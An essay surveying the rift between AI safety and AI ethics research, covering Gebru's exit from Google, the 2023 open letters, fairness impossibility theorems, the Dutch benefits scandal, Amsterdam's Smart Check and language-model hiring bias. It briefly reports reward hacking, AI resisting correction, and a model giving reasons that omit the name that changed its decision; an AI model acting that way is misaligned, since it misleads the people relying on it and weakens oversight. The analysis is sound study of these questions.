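Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. He soon decided that superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began working to prevent it from causing a disaster. Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky's website LessWrong attracted readers to the subject, and the effective altruism movement supplied recruits and much of the money. Few people in this community trained machine learning models. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public, including technology executives.

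Computer scientists had been writing about discrimination in data mining since at least 2008. The subject became much better known in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score some American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Less than a month later, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned the philosophers' worries into problems engineers could work on. One was reward hacking. They wrote that a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. They mentioned fairness and privacy among the related problems that others were studying.

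The other community soon had its own conference, now called FAccT, which first met in New York in February 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades" there, which tested three commercial systems that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The systems' error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, but no higher than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

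Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how the two groups came to explain AI failures differently. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institution that chose the objective and the inequalities in its records. Both explanations fit the Rotterdam case, where "yes fraud" was a poor label and the office using it existed to catch people breaking the rules.

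### Gebru and Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. With Bender and others she wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warned that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. In November a Google manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

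Gebru replied that she would remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how. Otherwise, she said, she would agree on a leaving date after a holiday. She also emailed a group of women at the company, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and complained about her email to the group. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. The foundation that later gave her an award takes the same view, according to BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026).

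Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave the company's account. He said the team had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that Google could not meet them, and that the company respected her decision to leave.

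The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ over whether an offer to leave later, under certain conditions, is a resignation. Google chose the date and cut off her access at once, which is closer to a dismissal, although she had said she would leave if it refused her terms. The paper's quality is a separate question. Dean may have been right that references were missing, but authors can normally add them without withdrawing a paper, and the conference accepted this one.

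Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter in Gebru's support. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead and co-author, saying that she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Many critics concluded that nobody could do honest research on a company's products while working for it, and Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from the industry. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in the same month that Gebru left Google. He and several colleagues also wanted to work differently, but they founded Anthropic, a company that warns about AI and also builds it.

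### The letters of 2023

The quarrel became public after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. The institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" in the letter's first footnote to support its statement that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

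Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied within days. They had written about the harm people do by building and selling large language models, and had denied that such models understand anything. They supported some of the letter's proposals, including marks that identify machine-made text and images. But they accused the institute of directing attention to an imaginary future, and wanted lawmakers to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Roytburg and Miller cite both the "broad support" for the moratorium and DAIR as signs of common ground between the two communities, although Gebru, who founded DAIR, was one of the letter's best-known opponents.

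On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many critics suspected the statement was a distraction because the executives had signed it. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that summer that discrimination was already happening and needed urgent attention, but that machines replacing people was a more serious threat, a ranking his critics objected to.

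In July the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office, published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. They objected to leaving catastrophic risk to engineers, though they did not dismiss the risk itself, arguing that technical methods cannot settle which risks count or whose values a system should follow. Even if a laboratory made a model do exactly what the laboratory wanted, everyone else would still have to ask who gave it the right to decide. Many safety researchers could accept this argument, since their definition of alignment leaves open whose intentions matter.

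The two communities have fared differently since then. On 30 September 2026, Gebru received one of the four Right Livelihood Awards, sometimes called the "Alternative Nobel". Associated Press' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that there were 200 nominees from 72 countries. The jury honoured her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026). At about the same time, Christiano joined the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

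### How separate the two fields are

"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (*First Monday*, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, is a qualitative study of how AI safety became a field. It covers four activities through which the community forms its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research itself, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student who reads the forums may be advised to work on AI risk, then do research that other forum members judge, and later carry the community's assumptions into a company or a ministry.

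Most new fields recruit and reward their own members, and fairness researchers also have their own conference. Safety is more unusual because much of its work appeared on its own websites without outside review, and because a few donors paid for so many parts of it. The prizes are harder to interpret. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity linked to effective altruism, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of AI risk, in either direction. A sceptic could have won if the fund had not collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange that financed it. But the fund's staff had already chosen the probability of an AI catastrophe as the question they would pay people to answer.

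Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the fields are by looking at who coauthors papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 hand-picked keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant results. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 44.6 percent contained only safety keywords, 45.9 percent contained only ethics keywords and 9.5 percent contained both.

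Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations are between two authors on the same side. If authors had chosen partners at random, the share would have been about 51 percent, so the separation is real. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, so Roytburg and Miller's description of these authors as "exclusively focused" on one subject cannot be right.

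Their own percentages show the difficulty. They found that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, that makes about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 0.831

The figures therefore fit together exactly if everyone belongs to one of two groups. But two authors who had published only on opposite sides could never have written a paper together, because that paper would appear in both their records. The calculation seems to have assigned at least some authors who published on both sides to a single side, so the size of the gap depends on how it assigned them.

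The other well-known result is weaker. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact depends on a few people. In their abstract, they attribute a similar figure to papers instead of authors. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so popular co-authors would connect most people in this network whatever its members studied. Comparing distances is more informative. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

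The apparent gap between the fields also depends on what counts as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them found by searching academic databases in November 2023, and sorted them into eight groups by the risk each one addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training pictures or blurred images that confuse a classifier. The smallest included papers on extinction and on systems that rewrite their own code or resist correction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary engineering work of making aircraft and power stations safe, and that treating extinction as its defining subject drives away people who could help.

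Their method partly explains this result. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard term in statistics for methods that cope with bad data. They required each paper to give safety as a motive, but a researcher can do that in one sentence. They also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on loss of control first appeared, and acknowledge that this limits their findings. The review is good evidence that many engineers work on safety without thinking about extinction, but it provides little evidence about the community Ahmed and her colleagues describe, which may hardly overlap with those engineers.

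*The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, adds a third party to the dispute by comparing one manifesto from each of three camps: MIRI's argument that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity, DAIR's research philosophy, and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks growth and technology can solve every material problem. Andreessen treats both existential risk and tech ethics as enemies of progress, so he, at least, sees the safety researchers and the critics as allies of each other.

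Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts are deterministic. MIRI expects extinction unless governments stop the race, Andreessen expects abundance unless they interfere, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. This makes determinism a very broad category, since all three forecasts depend on what people do. Common Dreams' *Women Fighting Authoritarianism and Corporate Power Honored With Right Livelihood Award* (2026) reports that Gebru said in a film about her award that "belief in human agency" kept her going, and DAIR's philosophy includes the right to refuse to build a harmful system. A single text also cannot represent a whole camp. Safety researchers less pessimistic than MIRI, such as Christiano, expect people's choices to affect the danger greatly.

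### Eugenics in the family tree

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the longtermist movement, make the most hostile case about where safety came from. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024), they trace the wish to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym:

| Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve the human body and mind |
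| Extropianism | An early, libertarian form of transhumanism, organised partly through a 1990s mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon set off an explosive growth in intelligence |
| Cosmism | Humans and their machines should spread through space and transform it |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, as the LessWrong community tries to do |
| Effective altruism | Donors and workers should do as much good as they can, using evidence |
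| Longtermism | Influencing the very distant future is a moral priority |

Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists kept the aim of a superior humanity but pursued it through technology instead of breeding. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The later movements shared many members. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and both he and Yudkowsky wrote for the extropian mailing list. In a 1996 email to that list, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023.

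The argument works best as a history of the founders. It explains much less about Bengio and Hinton, who spent decades building neural networks and became alarmed when the systems improved faster than they had expected. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the acronym presents groups that disagree as a conspiracy and leaves out left-wing transhumanists. It also covers people with opposing aims. Andreessen, who has called himself a "TESCREAList", wants to speed up AI, while Yudkowsky wants an international ban on superintelligence. Knowing that both men's ideas come from the same movements does not help predict which policy either will support.

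Gebru and Torres make a second argument that does not depend on where the ideas behind AI safety came from. Engineers can test a bridge or a translation program because they know what it is for. A system that is supposed to do everything has no specification to test it against, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with limited and well-defined purposes. A safety researcher could agree without knowing the history, and some have proposed much the same.

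Other critics find eugenics in the statistics behind machine learning. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, compared the heights of 928 adults with those of their parents. Parents three inches taller than average had children who were on average only about two inches taller. His follower Karl Pearson gave correlation its standard formula in 1896:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

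Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two measurements, and r runs from −1 to 1. If the two measurements have the same spread, r is also the slope of the least squares line that McQuillan uses to explain machine learning. Pearson became London's first professor of eugenics in 1911. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish schoolchildren in the East End of London and used it to argue against Jewish immigration.

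Wendy Chun makes this history central to *Discriminating Data*, which argues that the eugenicists used correlation to treat the past as a guide to a future they wanted to control, and that predictive systems keep this habit. But the method of least squares is older than eugenics. Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805, seventeen years before Galton was born, to calculate the orbits of comets. Researchers could also use correlation to challenge the prejudices of its inventors' circle. Alice Lee, a mathematician who worked with Pearson, used it to estimate the skull capacity of living people. In 1901 she reported that some eminent anatomists had smaller skulls than some women students, which was evidence against the belief that men were cleverer because their heads were bigger.

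### Superintelligence and the Cold War

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's essay for the magazine *Noema*, starts the story with the RAND Corporation, where American strategists calculated the likely course of a nuclear war. He argues that they encouraged people to see intelligence as pure calculation, which a machine could then do better than people. He follows the idea through I. J. Good and Yudkowsky to Bostrom, and says that Bostrom's careful classification of disasters made speculation look scientific.

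Parts of this ancestry are uncertain. According to O'Sullivan, Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, had spoken of machines that would improve their own design. But Ulam's recollection mentions only accelerating technological progress and a "singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as before. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that von Neumann considered runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s and rejected it. Turing and Good, two of the other founders, were British code-breakers who developed their ideas in England. RAND has a stronger connection to a different part of the history, because Allen Newell worked there when he, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, in the mid-1950s.

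O'Sullivan compares the work of Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theology because he finds it brilliant but detached from real AI systems, though he grants that it clarified questions about control. The comparison was fairer before researchers could run experiments. In 2016, they discussed reward hacking through a thought experiment about a cleaning robot, and Anthropic has since measured it in a real model.

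### What an origin can show

Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Pearson's formula is correct whatever he thought about Jewish children. Similarly, tracing the idea that a capable AI system would resist correction back to Huxley or RAND does not show that it is false. Whether a system would resist correction depends on the system and its training, not on whether effective altruists worry about it.

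The critics' best answer is that they are addressing a different question. O'Sullivan says the genealogy matters because it shows how an idea moved into institutions and gained money and advocates. People with money and influence choose which questions to investigate, and the others go unanswered. In their study, for example, Pearson and Moul could calculate their correlations correctly and still neglect to ask what better housing would have done for the children, since someone who assumes that ability is inherited has little reason to ask.

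This answer has some force when applied to AI, but it does not always favour the critics. Fairness research has patrons too, and DAIR began with money from large American foundations, but nobody would accept that as a reason to doubt the error rates in "Gender Shades". O'Sullivan also claims that concern about superintelligence spread because a rich movement promoted it, not because experts agreed. Money helped, but it was not why Hinton gave up his job at Google to talk about the danger. Separating the two causes would require comparing researchers who changed their minds after seeing new results with those who did so after receiving a grant.

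The genealogy is most useful when an old assumption survives in a current definition. Grba points out that Bostrom's early account of existential risk, from 2002, includes a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A peaceful and fair world that lasted a million years could therefore count as an existential catastrophe if its people chose to stop developing new technology. That makes sense to transhumanists, whose goal is to become more than human, but most people would want an argument for it. The argument about losing control of AI doesn't depend on that assumption, because someone who never wants to leave Earth or live past ninety has as much reason as a transhumanist to fear being ruled by machines.

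## Whether discrimination lies in the technique or in its use

We cannot infer from Galton's interest in breeding whether a welfare model must discriminate today. In its strict version, which McQuillan comes close to at times, the critics' claim is that a model trained on an unequal society's records will reproduce that society's hierarchy whatever the designers intend. If that is right, designers who try hard to remove the bias should fail, and the people who lose should be those who already had least. Several governments, companies and researchers have tried, and their results can be examined. However, no design can remove one kind of unfairness, because it follows from arithmetic.

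### What no score can avoid

Suppose a tax office checks the returns of 1,000 shopkeepers and 1,000 teachers. Half the shopkeepers and a fifth of the teachers have made a serious error. These shares are the groups' base rates. In each group, the office's score flags 80 percent of the people who have made an error, and 80 percent of the people it flags have made one.

The score flags 500 shopkeepers, of whom 400 have made an error and 100 have not. It flags 200 teachers, of whom 160 have made an error and 40 have not. But 500 shopkeepers and 800 teachers filed correct returns, so a shopkeeper who filed correctly has a 20 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 5 percent for a teacher who did.

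Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of careful people the score flags. The base rate is p, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of errors the score misses. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the shopkeepers and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the teachers. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

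The office can choose which inequality to accept. It could discard three quarters of the shopkeepers' flags at random, or flag another 126 randomly chosen teachers, about 120 of whom would have correct returns.

| What the office does | Errors found (shopkeepers / teachers) | Flags that are right | Careful people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the score as it is | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
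| Drops three quarters of the shopkeepers' flags | 20% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% |
| Flags 126 more teachers | 80% / 83% | 80% / 51% | 20% / 20% |

A more accurate score would give fewer false alarms in both groups. If 95 percent of flags were right and the score still found 80 percent of errors, the false positive rates would fall to about 4 percent and 1 percent. Careful shopkeepers would still be four times as likely to get a false alarm as careful people in the other group.

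In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions. In each group, about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. The average score of people with the outcome should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people without it.

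The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Call the average score of people without the outcome x, and the average score of people with it y. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, the average score of a whole group equals its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

Fairness requires x and y to be the same for both groups, so the left side of the second equation must also be the same. But the right side is 1 for the shopkeepers and 0.25 for the teachers. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the score is perfect, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

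Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a system of human decision-makers is open to the same criticism, since the proof does not depend on the use of a computer. An inspector who picks tax returns by hand faces the same conflict, but usually doesn't keep the records that would reveal it.

Both papers responded to the argument over COMPAS, the American reoffending score. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for either group. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and showed that both statements were true. Within two years, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With those rates, a score that was equally likely to be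 right when it labelled someone high-risk, and that missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, would have a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

However, "reoffended" in such data means that the police caught someone again. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, part of the 12-point difference in base rates comes from policing, as in the example of the two streets. The theorem takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it cannot show that the base rates are fair.

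An unequal error rate is therefore not enough to show that the technique itself is discriminatory, since careful human judges would produce one too. But this doesn't excuse the people who use the score, because they decide what happens to someone who scores high. Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. In that case, a mistakenly high score harms the defendant much less than a night in jail would.

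### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Critics often cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model the authorities used from 2013 to score how likely each application was to be inaccurate. The model used citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. A high score stopped the family's payments while an official investigated, but the official could not see what had raised the score. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of looking for them.

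Some parents lost everything they had received because of one missing signature. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes. The cabinet fell over the scandal in 2021, and the state was still paying compensation five years later. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed more than 69,000 claims. Each parent they recognised as a victim had received at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a minister's letter to the Dutch lower house.

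This is strong evidence that a government can use a model to discriminate, but weaker evidence for the strict claim, because someone chose to make citizenship an input. Amnesty International itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, whereas Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives it a "leading role". The smaller role fits the dates better, because the harsh enforcement began in 2011, two years before the model.

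The repayment rules alone could punish the poor more than the rich. The state covered up to 96 percent of childcare costs for families on low incomes and 33.3 percent for those on high incomes. If two such families each spent €6,000 on childcare and officials labelled both as fraudsters and reclaimed the whole benefit, the poorer family would owe €5,760 and the richer one about €2,000. Anyone with that label who owed more than €3,000 automatically counted as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and so could not pay in instalments. The poorer family would have to repay everything at once, even if officials had selected it at random.

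In a similar case in Denmark, Amnesty International found that one model used nationality to predict which benefit recipients had secretly moved abroad, and that 90 percent of the cases the model opened were not fraud, as Fortune (2024) reports. The objection to using nationality does not depend on that figure, which is a poor measure of accuracy unless we also know what random checks would have found. If one recipient in a hundred had moved away, a model that was right in 10 percent of the cases it opened would be ten times better than random checks.

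### A model that was meant to be fair

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of the strict claim, because the people who built it were trying not to discriminate. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, but left out age, gender and nationality. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input adds to a score.

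The first version still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but how differently depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures from the city:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Applicants flagged among those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
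| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant than when it flagged a non-Dutch one, but every other measure was worse for people without Dutch citizenship. Working backwards from the figures suggests that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones in these data counted as worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

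Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case when it says that reducing one kind of bias in this way will always increase another. The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow the gap in false alarms without making the flags less reliable for anyone, as the tax example showed. Amsterdam had no such model. It reweighted the training records, which almost closed the gap it cared about but widened the gap in how often flags were wrong. The change also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often.

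The results on past applications were good enough for the city to continue. In its entry in the national register of government algorithms (Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*), the city said the model was better than its staff at choosing which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and neither claim held up. The model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first version had wrongly flagged men more often. The official in charge ended the pilot that November.

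The city had adjusted the model for nationality and may have overcorrected, but it had not adjusted the model for gender. With so few applications, chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference would amount to about 26 women. A gap at least that large in either direction would appear about once in 13 trials even if the model treated men and women alike.

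Smart Check therefore partly supports the critics, since careful designers followed the usual advice and still could not control how their model treated people. But the bias did not consistently follow the existing hierarchy, because the model became biased against Dutch citizens. Caseworkers had shown a similar pattern before the pilot, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The city had checked their work for bias in the same way as the model's, which few governments do.

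Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told Pulitzer Center that ending the pilot was a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council of benefit recipients that opposed Smart Check, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that the council had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

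### Changing what the model predicts

The clearest case of a fix that worked comes from American hospitals, many of which use commercial scores to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

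The score did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. In this hospital's data the difference was about $1,800 a year. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

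Obermeyer and his colleagues then worked with the manufacturer to train a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. They measured bias by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with similar scores, and the new version reduced this gap by 84 percent. It still made predictions from past data, drawn from the same unequal health system. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technique reproduces hierarchy whatever its designers intend.

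The case still partly supports the critics. The manufacturer apparently meant no harm, yet its score was biased, and hospitals used it on millions of patients before outsiders with access to the data noticed the problem. Someone had to compare the score with patients' actual health to find the bias, and a company has little reason to do that for a profitable product unless a customer or a regulator asks.

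The repair was also possible only because hospitals record illness as well as spending. A welfare office that wanted to predict honest mistakes instead of "investigation worthiness" would first have to find out which of its past cases were honest mistakes. If it has only its investigators' opinions, the new target would still be based on opinion.

### Models beside judges and social workers

A government usually has to choose between a model and the people who would otherwise decide, though critics sometimes compare the model with perfect fairness instead. For bail, the best-known comparison of a model with judges is "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used records from New York City, where judges decided whether defendants waited for trial at home or in jail.

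Nobody can know how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so the researchers could not score every case. They relied instead on differences in strictness between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. They started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could see. They then let a model pick which of these people to jail, until it was jailing as many as a stricter judge would, and compared the results with the stricter judge's. In one simulation, the model cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in what the researchers called crime, which was mainly failure to appear in court. It could do better than the judges while reducing racial disparities.

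The simulated judges always followed the model, but real judges do not always do so. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score. Megan Stevenson's "Assessing Risk Assessment in Action" (2018) found that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. It found no effect on racial disparities after allowing for trends that differed across the state. Alex Albright (2019) studied the same reform and found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black.

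In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers including Kosuke Imai randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk score. Seeing the score did not clearly improve the judge's decisions, and the score alone generally did worse than the judge. This does not contradict the New York result, because the Dane County score was a simple points system, much less sophisticated than the New York model. Together, the two results show why a good simulation is not enough to justify buying a product.

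In one child protection agency, staff reduced the racial disparity that a model would have produced. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the Allegheny County neglect score that Eubanks had written about. They calculated that if staff had always followed the score, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The actual gap was 9 points, because staff often disagreed with the score. Staff told the researchers that they looked at the circumstances of the particular report, while the score drew mostly on the family's past contact with the authorities.

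Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills reported more favourable results from a randomised trial of a different child protection score. When staff could see the score, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities narrowed. In both places, people could overrule the model. These studies suggest that the result depends on what the score predicts, what information staff have that the model lacks, and whether they are free to use it. They do not support a general rule that either models or people are fairer.

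### Language models and job applicants

Some recent tests of hiring fit the strict claim least well, because they found bias in the opposite direction from the historical one. Researchers usually send out or score identical applications under different names. In a famous experiment on human employers, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.45 percent.

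In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar test on language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which their makers have since replaced. They gave the models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple form, the test found almost no bias.

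Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even though the warnings were still there. Any bias favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

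The researchers suspected that the wording about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias remained about as large when they removed that wording. It also appeared when they replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Nobody has shown what causes the preference, though developers' efforts to train models not to discriminate are one possibility.

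Denying a white man an interview because of his name is also discrimination, but a technique that always reproduced the existing hierarchy should not produce this result. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) that found differences of only 1 to 2 percent, with models rating women higher than similar men but giving lower scores to Black men. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description, and found that these preferred white-sounding names in 85 percent of tests and women's names in only 11 percent. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task.

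Race and gender are also the biases that developers have worked on most. Karvonen and Marks mention studies that found bias against applicants with disabilities and bias related to education and politics. If a company corrects only the biases that journalists are likely to test, groups nobody tests for may still lose out. That would be a kind of hierarchy, but it would reflect public attention more than old records.

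The models' explanations did not help find the problem. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name changed the decision on 63 résumés. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the model's reasoning for those cases. An employer who asked for reasons would have received plausible ones about skills and experience. McQuillan's worry about decisions without a contestable reason applies here in a slightly different form, because the applicant gets a reason, but it omits the factor that changed the decision.

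Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the calculation inside four models whose workings are public. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers took the average list for white-associated examples and subtracted the average for Black-associated ones, which gave them a direction, u, that corresponds roughly to race. They did the same for gender. For each list v they then calculated

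v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white-associated texts averaged 3 along this direction and Black-associated texts averaged 1, the formula would set everyone to 2. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

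So editing the model's internal numbers worked where instructions had failed, at least for two characteristics that the researchers treated as having only two values each. The tests did not include the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. An employer who rents a closed model from OpenAI or Google cannot edit those numbers, so the repair depends on the company that owns the model.

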